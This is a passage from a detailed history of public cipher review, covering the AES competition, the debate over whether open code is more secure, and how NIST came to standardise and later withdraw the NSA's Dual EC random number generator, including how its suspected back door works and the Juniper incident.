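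Competitors found several of these. Lars Knudsen, a designer of Serpent, and Vincent Rijmen, a designer of Rijndael, attacked LOKI97. Eli Biham of the Serpent team and Niels Ferguson of the Twofish team worked with Alex Biryukov on the attack on MAGENTA. Three of Twofish's designers, including Schneier, attacked FROG. The other two candidates found to have flaws were DEAL and HPC. In HPC, one 128-bit key in every 256 had about a billion equivalent keys, which encrypted data identically.

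A team that broke a rival's cipher removed a competitor and added to its own list of breaks, the credential Schneier and Snow thought mattered, whereas a journal referee gains little by finding a mistake. Such a team also had a motive to exaggerate, but the ciphers and the attacks were both public, so others could check the claims. NIST confirmed the attacks on LOKI97 and MAGENTA, and its statistical tests confirmed HPC's equivalent keys. The Twofish team found that its attack on a shortened version of its own cipher did not work, and withdrew the attack.

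NIST allowed small changes between rounds but refused any that would make most of the existing analysis obsolete. It rejected a revised version of the candidate CRYPTON for this reason. It also preferred ciphers that had needed no security repairs, because it thought one weakness might point to others. These rules would have counted against the amateur in Schneier's story, who kept patching his cipher after each break.

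NIST named five finalists in August 1999. When the second round closed in May 2000, NIST had received 136 sets of comments and 37 papers for a third conference, and it posted them all on its website.

### Why people attack part of a cipher

Nobody found an attack on the full version of any finalist. The evidence about the finalists' strength came from attacks on shortened versions, like researchers' earlier attacks on shortened versions of Skipjack.

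Rijndael's designers, for example, published the first such attack on it in their own submission. With a 128-bit key, the full cipher has ten rounds. Breaking four rounds takes about 500 steps, and breaking five takes about a trillion. The designers' attack on six rounds took 2^72 steps, which Ferguson and colleagues cut to 2^44, or about 18 trillion. They also broke seven rounds, but that attack takes 2^120 steps and needs the encryptions of nearly all 2^128 possible blocks, which would already let an attacker look up almost any message without the key.

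As with Skipjack, the rounds that nobody has reached give a rough measure of how much attacks can improve before the cipher is in trouble. This is how the finalists stood in October 2000:

| Cipher | Designers | Full rounds | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 16 core rounds, plus 16 simpler mixing rounds | 11 core rounds, with the mixing removed | High |
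| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, 12 or 14, depending on the key | 7 of 10, or 9 of 14 | Adequate |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five colleagues | 16 | 6 | High |

Skipjack, with 31 of 32 rounds attacked, would have looked poor in this company.

Nechvatal and colleagues discuss the measure's problems at length. A cipher could be secure with n rounds even if n − 1 rounds are breakable. Rounds also differ between ciphers, since one round of Rijndael changes the whole block while Twofish needs two. The measure also penalises ciphers that more people try to attack. NIST knew of no outsider who had broken a version of Twofish weakened only by removing rounds, and thought the cipher's complexity might have hindered analysis. Twofish's low figure of six could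 mean that the cipher was strong or that few people had tried hard to break it. Members of the Serpent and Twofish teams, whose ciphers did well by such ratios, had proposed using them to compare the finalists.

The attacks on shortened versions that NIST tabulated came from eleven papers. Eight of those papers had a finalist's designer among the authors; five attacked a rival's cipher and three the designers' own. The reviewers were about as good a group as anyone could have assembled in 2000, but they were a small circle who read each other's work, so their checks were not fully independent.

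### A choice that others could argue with

NIST's selection team considered scoring each cipher numerically but dropped the idea because nobody could agree on how to weight the criteria. It explained its decision in a report of more than a hundred pages. The team thought that any of the five finalists would serve well, and chose Rijndael because it ran fast on almost every platform, needed little memory and was comparatively easy to protect against attackers who measure a chip's timing or power use. In one test on a small 8-bit processor, Serpent took 13 times as many clock cycles as Rijndael to encrypt a block.

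The team called its assessment of the finalists' security "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem". It also described the main objections to Rijndael, the winner. Richard Schroeppel, who had designed HPC, worried that Rijndael's S-box followed an algebraic formula with only nine terms, far fewer than a random table would have had. He argued that if the formula for five rounds turned out to have only a million terms, an attacker with two million messages and their encryptions could break the cipher by solving linear equations. NIST replied that this had not led to an attack. Others wanted more rounds. NIST declined, partly because supporters of the change disagreed about how many to add and partly because it would have invalidated much of the performance testing.

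Someone who cared more about security margin than speed could read all this and reasonably prefer Serpent. Readers of the Skipjack panel's report could not have disputed the panel's conclusions on technical grounds like these, because they never saw the cipher.

NIST announced its choice on October 2, 2000. It released a draft standard the following February, took comments for another 90 days and published the final version on November 26, 2001.

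Rijndael's two designers were Belgian, which was bound to reassure foreign users of an American standard, but the open process probably mattered more. Foreign governments did not have to rely on assurances from NIST or the NSA that the cipher was sound, because their own cryptographers could attack it, and many had. The tables in DES had caused much suspicion, but Rijndael's table, called an S-box, came from a published mathematical rule that left little room to hide a back door. Its designers said that anyone who still suspected one could replace the table. Even the NSA's contribution on hardware speed was a public paper.

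Outsiders still had to trust that no agency knew of an attack that the public didn't, as the NSA and IBM had known of differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. By 2000 that technique was standard and there were far more academic cryptanalysts, so the assumption was safer than before, though no competition could prove it. After a later scandal, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reviewed the agency's methods and strongly encouraged open competitions where appropriate (*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014).

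### The many-eyes argument

While NIST was running its competition, programmers were arguing more broadly about whether publishing a system's workings makes it safer. Many open-source developers believed that publishing their source code made their software more secure. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of the argument in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

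Raymond's slogan leaves out a condition. In the fuller version, quoted by Meneely (2011) in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Raymond wrote that the fix will be obvious to someone if there are enough testers and co-developers, who are people already working on the code. He was also writing about bugs in general, most of which annoy somebody. Users complain when a program crashes, but a security hole, like a flaw in a cipher, can stay hidden until someone attacks it.

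Opponents replied that publishing code also helps attackers. Each side described a real effect, so the question was which was larger.

### Anderson's model

In 2002, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and one of Serpent's designers, tried to settle the dispute over openness mathematically. He concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

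He assumed a system with enough flaws for statistics to apply. People test it at random, remove each flaw when they find it and introduce no new ones. Suppose that a given flaw has a small chance r of showing up in any one test. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−rt), so it contributes r × e^(−rt) to the chance that the next test finds something. Common flaws contribute little, because testers have almost certainly removed them already. Very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever show up. Most of the remaining danger comes from flaws with r somewhere near 1/t. Adding up the contributions gives, over a wide range of t,

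E ≈ K/t

where E is the chance that the next test finds a flaw and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. This fits a rule that safety engineers already knew, that a complex system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 100,000 hours without failing.

Suppose that closing the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' t tests are then only as effective as t/λ tests with the source. An attacker who had the source would therefore find a flaw with probability K/(t/λ), or λK/t, per test. But the attacker doesn't have it either, which divides the probability by λ and gives K/t again.

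For example, if K = 1 and testing lasts 10,000 hours, an attacker on the open system needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole. If closing the system makes holes ten times harder to find, the defenders' 10,000 hours are equivalent to only 1,000 hours of open testing. An attacker with the source would then need about 1,000 hours to find a remaining hole, and an attacker without it would need ten times as long, or 10,000 hours.

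One objection is that a company can give the source to its own testers and deny it to everyone else, so that only the attackers are slowed down. Anderson replied that a company may have dozens of paid testers but tens of thousands of outside users trying early releases without the source. Even if λ were 100, the users' testing would soon outweigh the staff's. This seems right for crashes but is less convincing for security holes, which ordinary users seldom run into and might not recognise.

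### What breaks the tie

Anderson did not think real systems were ideal, and he spent much of the paper on ways one side gets an advantage.

Whether openness helps attackers or defenders depends partly on who moves first. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search Linux's source code to see whether it applies, while finding out whether it works on Windows takes more effort.

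Vendors also have reasons not to fix flaws they know about. Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. In the model, testers remove a flaw as soon as they find it. If a company keeps its code closed and doesn't fix the bugs reported to it, the defenders lose the benefit of their testing, and outsiders may never find out.

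Attackers can also concentrate their effort. Anderson compared them to bandits who can gather to rob any one bank while the sheriff has to guard every bank. A component's security depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and he doubted that volunteers would study Linux's smart-card drivers as closely as a hostile government might.

Rare flaws make matters worse for the defence, whether the system is open or closed. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who needs only one flaw, no matter which, will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, with only a 0.1% chance that they include the attacker's.

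Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that the equivalence theorem had caused consternation because people took it to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. The AES competition shows why that doesn't follow. The theorem's statistical argument concerns large programs with many bugs, so it hardly applies to something as small as a cipher. More importantly, NIST opened the candidates to attack before anyone depended on them. Someone who broke LOKI97 in 1998 had no system in use to attack with the result, so the best use for it was to publish.

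The model also leaves out what outsiders can know. Even if an open and a closed system were equally secure, outsiders could find out much more about the testing of the open one. A customer of the closed system has to ask the vendor about its testing.

### Two years in public view

In 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw became known as Heartbleed. A computer could check that a connection was still alive by sending the other computer a short message and asking for it back. The request included the length of the message, but OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

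The faulty code was public the whole time. According to *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, a post by the software security company Mend, it went undetected for about two years despite its enormous number of users. Any of them could have read the code, but almost all of them only ran the software, which would never have revealed the problem. Users who don't read the code, even millions of them, add nothing to n in the earlier calculation.

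Heartbleed counts heavily against the slogan, because the bug was simple to understand and still nobody reported it for two years. It counts much less against Anderson, whose model allows for old flaws in open systems and who claims only that closing those systems would not help on average. Heartbleed is also a single case, and it does not show that a company with secret code would have done better, since closed software might have kept a similar flaw for longer without anyone outside knowing.

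It was not unusual, though. Nixon Peabody's *Open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020) reports a finding by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, that vulnerabilities in such code go undetected for four years on average. That average can include only flaws that someone eventually found.

### More reviewers, more flaws

Meneely studied three open-source projects, the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and found that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a security vulnerability after release. If security depended on the number of people who had seen the code, these files should have had fewer vulnerabilities.

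Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) later studied who reviewed files rather than who changed them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, they analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed security holes.

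Difficult and exposed code is likely to have both more reviewers and more holes, and a correlation cannot separate this from an effect of the reviewers themselves, so the first result probably doesn't mean that reviewers cause flaws. Reviewers may also relax when they know that several others are looking. The second result could arise if experienced reviewers happened to work on safer files, although one would expect projects to assign them the dangerous ones. Together, the results suggest that reviewers' security experience matters more than their number, which is roughly what the calculation with p and n predicts when most reviewers have a p near zero for this kind of flaw.

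Anyone could examine the 15 AES candidates, but some received more attention than others. Nechvatal and colleagues reported in 1999 that NIST had received no comments on the security of some candidates, so the absence of a reported attack on those ciphers was little evidence that they were secure. They also noted that public confidence in a candidate depended more on its designers' reputations and earlier work than on the type of cipher. NIST responded by cutting the field to five, so that cryptanalysts would spend the second round on the same few ciphers.

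## How NIST came to standardise a suspect random number generator, 2003 to 2014

In June 2006, less than five years after it finished AES, NIST published a standard for generating random numbers. One of its four generators, Dual EC, came from the NSA, which had also chosen the generator's two main constants. Whoever chose those constants could do so in a way that let them predict the generator's output.

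Skipjack's reviewers had about five weeks and found no weakness. Experts did find a weakness in Dual EC before the standard was published, and the drafting committee knew of it by 2005. Mainly because it trusted the NSA, NIST kept endorsing the generator until leaked documents made the news in 2013.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers pick fresh secret numbers and use them to make the key for the connection. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the key, however good the cipher is.

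Computers gather a little true randomness from physical sources and use an algorithm, called a pseudorandom number generator, to produce from it as many numbers as they need. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so it must be practically impossible to work out the state from the outputs.

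Attackers do see some outputs. At the start of a connection under TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, each computer sends the other a random number unencrypted. It may then use the next number from the same generator as a secret for making the key.

### Dual EC and its back door

An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

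Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x(sQ) is the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ, then

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Neither calculation is practical to reverse, so the generator looks safe. The trouble, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), is that there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can take the point sQ and multiply it by d:

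d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so the attacker can calculate every later output without learning s. Since the output leaves out 16 bits of x(sQ), the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against a little more output.

The same trick works with ordinary powers if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Raising Q to the power s then replaces multiplying the point Q by s. Let Q = 5, and suppose the designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes P = 10, the remainder of 5^3. If the state is 7, the output is 17, the remainder of 5^7, and the next state is 14, the remainder of 10^7. An observer who sees the 17 and knows that d is 3 can calculate 17^3 = 4,913, which also leaves a remainder of 14. The observer now knows the state and can predict the next output, which is 13, the remainder of 5^14.

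Hiding part of the output doesn't help much. In five binary digits, 17 is 10001. If the generator leaves out the first digit, the observer sees 0001, which could be 1 or 17. Cubing these gives possible states of 1 and 14, which would give next outputs of 5 and 13. The generator then produces 1101, the last four binary digits of 13, so the first output was 17.

Anyone could find d in this toy version by trying a few powers, but on the real curve the best known methods take about 2^128 steps.

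The back door works only if somebody knows d. Studying P and Q can't reveal whether anybody does, because some value of d exists whichever points the designer picks. A designer who uses a secret number to calculate one point from the other knows d, while one who picks both points at random doesn't, and can demonstrate this by picking them in public. A competent reviewer therefore had a good chance of discovering that Dual EC could have a back door, but p in the earlier calculation was practically zero for discovering that it did have one.

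### Three standards from one draft

Work on a standard for random number generators began around 1998 in X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a December 2013 presentation, that the work made little progress until it became mainly a project of NIST and the NSA. Kelsey joined in 2003, the year Dual EC entered the draft. NIST later developed its own standard from much the same text, partly because the public couldn't get X9's documents, so academics couldn't comment on them.

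The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already drafted its own random number standard, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on ISO's 2003 draft, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement. The replacement was based on X9's draft and included Dual EC, with the values of P and Q that NIST would later publish. ISO accepted the replacement and issued its standard in 2005.

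Dual EC eventually appeared in standards from X9, ISO and NIST, but all three came from one draft, and the NSA had supplied the generator. A buyer might have mistaken them for three separate endorsements. The case resembles that of the ten organisations in the first section, nine of which had only read the tenth's report.

The NSA's part was also hard to see. At a public workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of the company Entrust presented Dual EC and defended its slowness by saying it offered "increased assurance". NSA staff took part in the workshop but didn't present the generator, and none of the workshop documents named its designer. When NIST published the standard, it listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, as the authors. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source. Readers trying to judge whether the designer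 had an interest in misleading them would therefore have considered the wrong designer.

### Where did Q come from?

In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. This meant that somebody had picked a secret number and calculated Q from it, and anyone who kept that number could easily work out d.

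Johnson also mentioned another way of generating Q, which would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret number. But he wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he hadn't seen the significance of this at the time.

By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out how the back door would operate. Both took part in X9's discussions, but they apparently didn't report it there. Certicom instead applied for patents on using the back door and on avoiding it. Brown later said that he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", and had expected the louder publicity that followed to make X9 and NIST withdraw the points. The patent application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, but hardly anyone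 noticed it until 2013.

Niels Ferguson, a designer of Twofish who by then worked at Microsoft, reported the same attack to the committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. A classified procedure might keep d from everyone else, but it did not address the worry that the NSA itself had kept d.

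Kelsey acknowledged in his slides that the obvious response would have been to generate new, verifiably random points and make those the standard. But at least one vendor had already built the original points into a product, and the committee didn't think the back door was a real threat. It instead added an appendix that told users how to generate their own points.

NIST's standard allowed vendors to generate their own points, but almost everything else in it discouraged them from doing so. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014), a page on a website where Bernstein, Lange and other researchers collect material on the case, quotes the relevant passages. The standard advised using the listed points "to avoid using potentially weak points" and required them for certification under FIPS 140-2, the government's rules for cryptographic products. A vendor that generated its own points because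 it distrusted the NSA would therefore lose the certificate. Kelsey knew of nobody who had used the option.

### Biased numbers

The second objection concerned a more ordinary defect, a slight bias in the output. Only about half of all 256-bit numbers are the horizontal coordinate of a point on the curve. When Dual EC drops 16 bits, each possible output stands for about 32,768 valid coordinates, but the exact number typically differs from the average by around 0.4%. Outputs that stand for more coordinates turn up slightly too often.

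In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper about the bias in Dual EC and called the generator flawed. He thought the bias had a modest practical effect but was unacceptable in a generator of this kind. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, improved his attack and wrote that there was no reason to use Dual EC.

Dropping more bits, so that the generator released only 128 of the 256, would have made the unevenness negligible. It would also have shut the back door, because an attacker who knew d would have had 2^128 possibilities to try for each output instead of 65,536. Nobody seems to have pointed out this second effect in 2006. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

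NIST's later collection of public comments omits both papers. Gjøsteen's had missed the official February 1 deadline, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other comments that arrived on February 3 and March 31. NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

### A repair and a public warning

The 2006 version let users mix extra input, such as the time, into the state s before each request, which hindered attackers. An attacker who saw only one block of output could calculate x(sP), but this was no longer the next state because the generator had since changed s. Even guessing the extra input correctly didn't help.

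In March 2007 NIST revised the standard so that the generator updated its state once more at the end of each request, before mixing in anything new. The attacker could now calculate the updated state and only had to guess the extra input. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but a simpler and faster change would have done that without restoring the back door. Lange did not notice the revision until January 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*.

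Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the problem publicly in August 2007, in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They explained how whoever had generated the points might predict the generator's output, without accusing anyone of doing so. That November, Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm.

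NIST was right that there was no such evidence, but nobody outside the NSA could have obtained any. The letter presented the lack of evidence as reassuring, even though the published points would not show whether anyone knew d. Preneel, one of the experts who later reviewed the case, thought NIST should have found out who generated the points and told the public.

### The disclosures of 2013

On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson described, and that the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse".

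Within days, NIST "strongly" advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment, as GCN (2013), a trade publication for government technology staff, reported. NIST removed the generator from its draft in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

The evidence about the designer's intentions had changed since 2007 but the mathematics had not, which suggests how much NIST's earlier decision had depended on its opinion of the NSA.

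### Seven reviewers

In February 2014 NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how NIST made cryptographic standards. The board recruited seven experts, known as the Committee of Visitors. They were Vint Cerf of Google, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, Ellen Richey of Visa, the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest, and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute, which accredits X9.

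Federal law on advisory committees barred the seven experts from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. Readers could see where the experts disagreed, as they could not with the Skipjack panel's joint report.

The experts had little more time than the Skipjack panel. They held two conference calls and a one-day meeting on May 29. Five of the seven dated their reports within eight days of that meeting, Rivest the day after it. NIST had not carried out a formal investigation for them to check. Nobody from the NSA attended the meeting, and the agency was still deciding which of its communications with NIST to release. The experts therefore relied heavily on NIST's account of its own mistakes, although that account was unusually self-critical.

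The committee members disagreed about what they had been able to see. Cerf wrote that the committee had completely open access to any document it requested. Preneel wrote that it did not have the source documents, Richey wrote that it had reviewed no original documents except legal ones, and Rivest wrote that the material then under freedom-of-information review was unavailable.

All the same, nobody defended the decision to include Dual EC as it stood. The main differences were over how to explain it.

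Felten was the most direct about deference, concluding that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had given way to the NSA on both the bias and the possible back door. He thought it highly likely that the NSA had planted a back door, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Rivest was harsher about the NSA and called the generator "the smoking gun".

Lipner described a series of procedural failures. X9's text had passed into NIST's draft without full review, and NIST had not asked whether certifying existing devices was worth the uncertainty about the points. He saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. Cerf thought the NIST staff had probably been too hard on themselves, though he agreed that removing the generator was justified.

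Lipner and Felten had heard the same presentation, so they probably disagreed because they gave different weight to the leaked documents. Lipner noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations, while Felten treated the documents as confirming that the NSA had a programme to weaken standards. NIST's records could hardly settle the matter, since a plan to deceive NIST would not appear in them.

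Preneel judged NIST negligent but said there was not enough information to decide whether it had been complicit. Without the documents, he could not rule out pressure on NIST's staff or managers, and he doubted that such pressure would have left a written trace. A proper reconstruction would have had to cover 17 years and three standards bodies. Richey found NIST's explanation plausible but said the review had not gone deep enough to test it conclusively.

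### How the objections got lost

A few experts objected to Dual EC separately, in committee discussions, academic papers, a conference talk and a magazine column. NIST and X9 could deal with these objections one at a time, and the NSA had an answer to each. No formal panel ever examined the standard and voted it down, and the Committee of Visitors reviewed it only after it had failed.

In the 2015 presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey gives four causes: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, the editing group was insular, the group's dynamics favoured Dual EC, and NIST kept poor records.

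According to Felten, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff, so its people spent their limited time on the other generators, which they understood better. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked a passage about Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked whether Johnson, a colleague or "one of the NSA guys" could look it over. Later in the draft, he wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here". But the people best able to correct the draft included the designers of the generator it described.

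The editing group was small, and most of its members worked for the government. Kelsey says that the group ignored or minimised outside feedback and that one of its members championed Dual EC. Felten adds that standards committees work by compromise and will often accept what one determined member wants if it seems harmless to everyone else. This is risky for a security standard, because a well-made back door also seems harmless, though the same approach may be sensible for settling the format of a bank message.

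Having separate X9 and NIST standards processes made the design harder to change. Companies started building products from X9's draft before NIST began its own standard, and NIST then heard that changes would inconvenience them. NIST said in 2014 that it had left Dual EC alone partly because the Defense Department was using it too. The longer a design stays in draft, the more users it has who will argue against fixing it. With AES, NIST had invited attacks before anyone was using the design.

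Because records were poor, nobody had to resolve an objection before NIST published the standard. Lipner found no clear evidence that NIST had considered each concern, resolved it and recorded a decision. People raised the same problems several times, and participants could believe that someone had dealt with them.

NIST told the reviewers that it had asked itself whether it believed Dual EC had a back door. In hindsight, it thought the right question was whether a generator that might have one belonged in a standard at all. To answer the first question, NIST had to judge the honesty of the NSA, whose staff it had worked with for years, whereas anyone who followed the generator's algebra could have answered the second.

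NIST did have some reason to trust the NSA. The agency's unexplained help with the S-boxes in DES had turned out to be sound. It had also improved a NIST standard for hashing, a way of condensing data into a short fingerprint, again without explaining the change. The NSA looked very good on knowledge and record, the two conditions that outsiders can check most easily. But a generator that only the NSA could predict would have been extremely useful for its intelligence work.

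Felten argued that including Dual EC would have been a mistake even if NIST had known for certain that the NSA was honest. Everyone else would still have had to take NIST's word for it, and many would have refused to use the standard. This seems right, since a foreign bank has no access to whatever convinced NIST.

### Cheap remedies

NIST could have left Dual EC out of the standard and lost very little. The standard already contained three other generators, and according to Bernstein and colleagues, Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

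Felten suggested that if NIST wanted to keep the generator, it should choose new points in a public ceremony, using a procedure already in the standard's appendix. The usual method is to hash a public string of characters and turn the result into a point. Since nobody can control the hash's output, nobody can choose the relation between P and Q. Anyone can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the points came from the string.

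The three-way combination that some people proposed for the DES tables in 1976 would have suited Dual EC, because almost any random point can serve as Q. NIST, the NSA and an outside group could each have committed to a secret random point. They could then have revealed the three points together and added them to make Q. The NSA could have known d only if both of the others had colluded with it.

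NIST could also have changed the generator itself. Releasing fewer bits would have fixed both the bias and the back door. Felten also suggested putting the output through a one-way function, so that nobody could recover the point sQ from it. This would have protected users from vendors too, since a vendor that generates its own P and Q can plant a back door as easily as the NSA could.

The NSA defended its own points mainly on the grounds that customers had already invested in them. Preneel thought this argument very weak. Two computers must use the same cipher to understand each other, but each generates its random numbers privately, and neither can tell which points the other used. NIST could have recommended new points for new products and kept certifying the old devices.

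### What the back door was worth

After the warnings of 2007, most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC. But more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, though NIST cautioned that this didn't mean many products ran it. BSAFE, a widely used software library from RSA Security, ran it by default.

In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven colleagues tested what an attacker who knew d could do to real TLS software. They didn't know the NSA's d, if there was one, so they replaced the points in each library with their own and attacked the resulting connections. These are the longest times they needed to recover the generator's state, using a small cluster of 16 processors:

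| Software | Dual EC the default? | What the attacker has | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Yes | One connection | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | One connection | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | A series of connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | One connection | About 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, with a bug repaired | No | One connection and all the extra input | About 1 second |
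| OpenSSL, with a bug repaired | No | One connection and all the extra input except the exact microsecond | 83 minutes |

The difficulty of the attack depends mostly on how much random data each program sends unencrypted. BSAFE for C happened to reveal a full block, which left an attacker only 16 bits to guess, while BSAFE for Java left 32. An attacker could also record a connection and decrypt it years later.

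Because of the bug in OpenSSL, the certified version failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so probably nobody had ever used it there. A laboratory had certified that version without establishing that the generator ran, yet certification was the reason NIST gave for protecting the NSA's points.

RSA's reason for making such a slow generator its default is disputed. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred method in BSAFE. RSA denied the accusation, though the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, found the denial unclear. He also allowed that RSA might have chosen Dual EC innocently, because it was a NIST standard. In that case, RSA was trusting a standard for which NIST had relied on the NSA.

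Richard George, a retired technical director on the NSA's defensive side, offered an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said he had wanted Dual EC in the standard so that his own people could use it, and had expected it to be too ugly and slow for anyone else. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and carry out the attack in practice, and that no one had. Bernstein and colleagues had posted the results of such an attack the month before.

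George's account could explain why the NSA wanted Dual EC certified, but not why it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q. If Reuters was right about the payment, the NSA hardly expected everyone else to avoid the generator. An NSA employee also co-wrote a 2008 proposal, Extended Random, to make computers send more random data at the start of a TLS connection. Bernstein and colleagues could find no sound security reason for it, but it would have cut the work of a typical Dual EC attack from about 2^31 steps to 2^15. This evidence makes a deliberate back door the much more likely explanation. It isn't proof, since nobody has published d, and in December 2024 Green and Justin Schuh were still debating on a podcast whether Dual EC was a plot or a blunder (Security Cryptography Whatever's *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green*).

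There is no public count of the communications decrypted this way. Rivest thought that the direct damage to users might be small, because few had used Dual EC, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. Suspicion spread to standards that may have been sound, such as NIST's digital signature standard, for which the NSA had also chosen the elliptic curves' starting values. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the agency, it could have found one by trying about a million starting values. He had no evidence that it had done so, and Preneel reported that most experts believed the curves were fine. But NIST could have prevented the question by choosing the values itself in public. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that the affair strengthened the wish of some governments and companies to write their own standards,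 although no credible alternative to NIST had emerged.

The clearest known case of abuse involved attackers who didn't need the NSA's secret. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added unauthorised code to the software of its NetScreen devices, which organisations use to encrypt traffic between their offices. The devices had used a generator based on Dual EC for years. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) reports that one of the changes replaced Q, which let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic just by recording it. *On Juniper backdoor* (Green, 2015) dates the tampering to 2012, so it had gone unnoticed for about three years.

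Rivest had described the suspected back door as one that only the NSA could use, as long as the agency kept its secret and nobody else calculated it. Felten had objected that such a back door would also expose users to other attackers. At Juniper, the attackers only had to replace a few constants in a generator that already had a place for a back door, and the devices kept encrypting as usual.

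## Cipher review after Dual EC, 2014 to 2026

NIST had to remove Dual EC from the standard and take on the harder task of changing the process that had let an interested party's design through despite repeated objections.

### What NIST changed

In the random number standard, NIST had mentioned the NSA's staff only in the acknowledgements. Kelsey said in his 2015 presentation that NIST would name every co-author as an author and identify the NSA's contributions. Romine (2014) reported in *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* that NIST had also published its memorandum of understanding with the NSA and begun to reconsider the terms.

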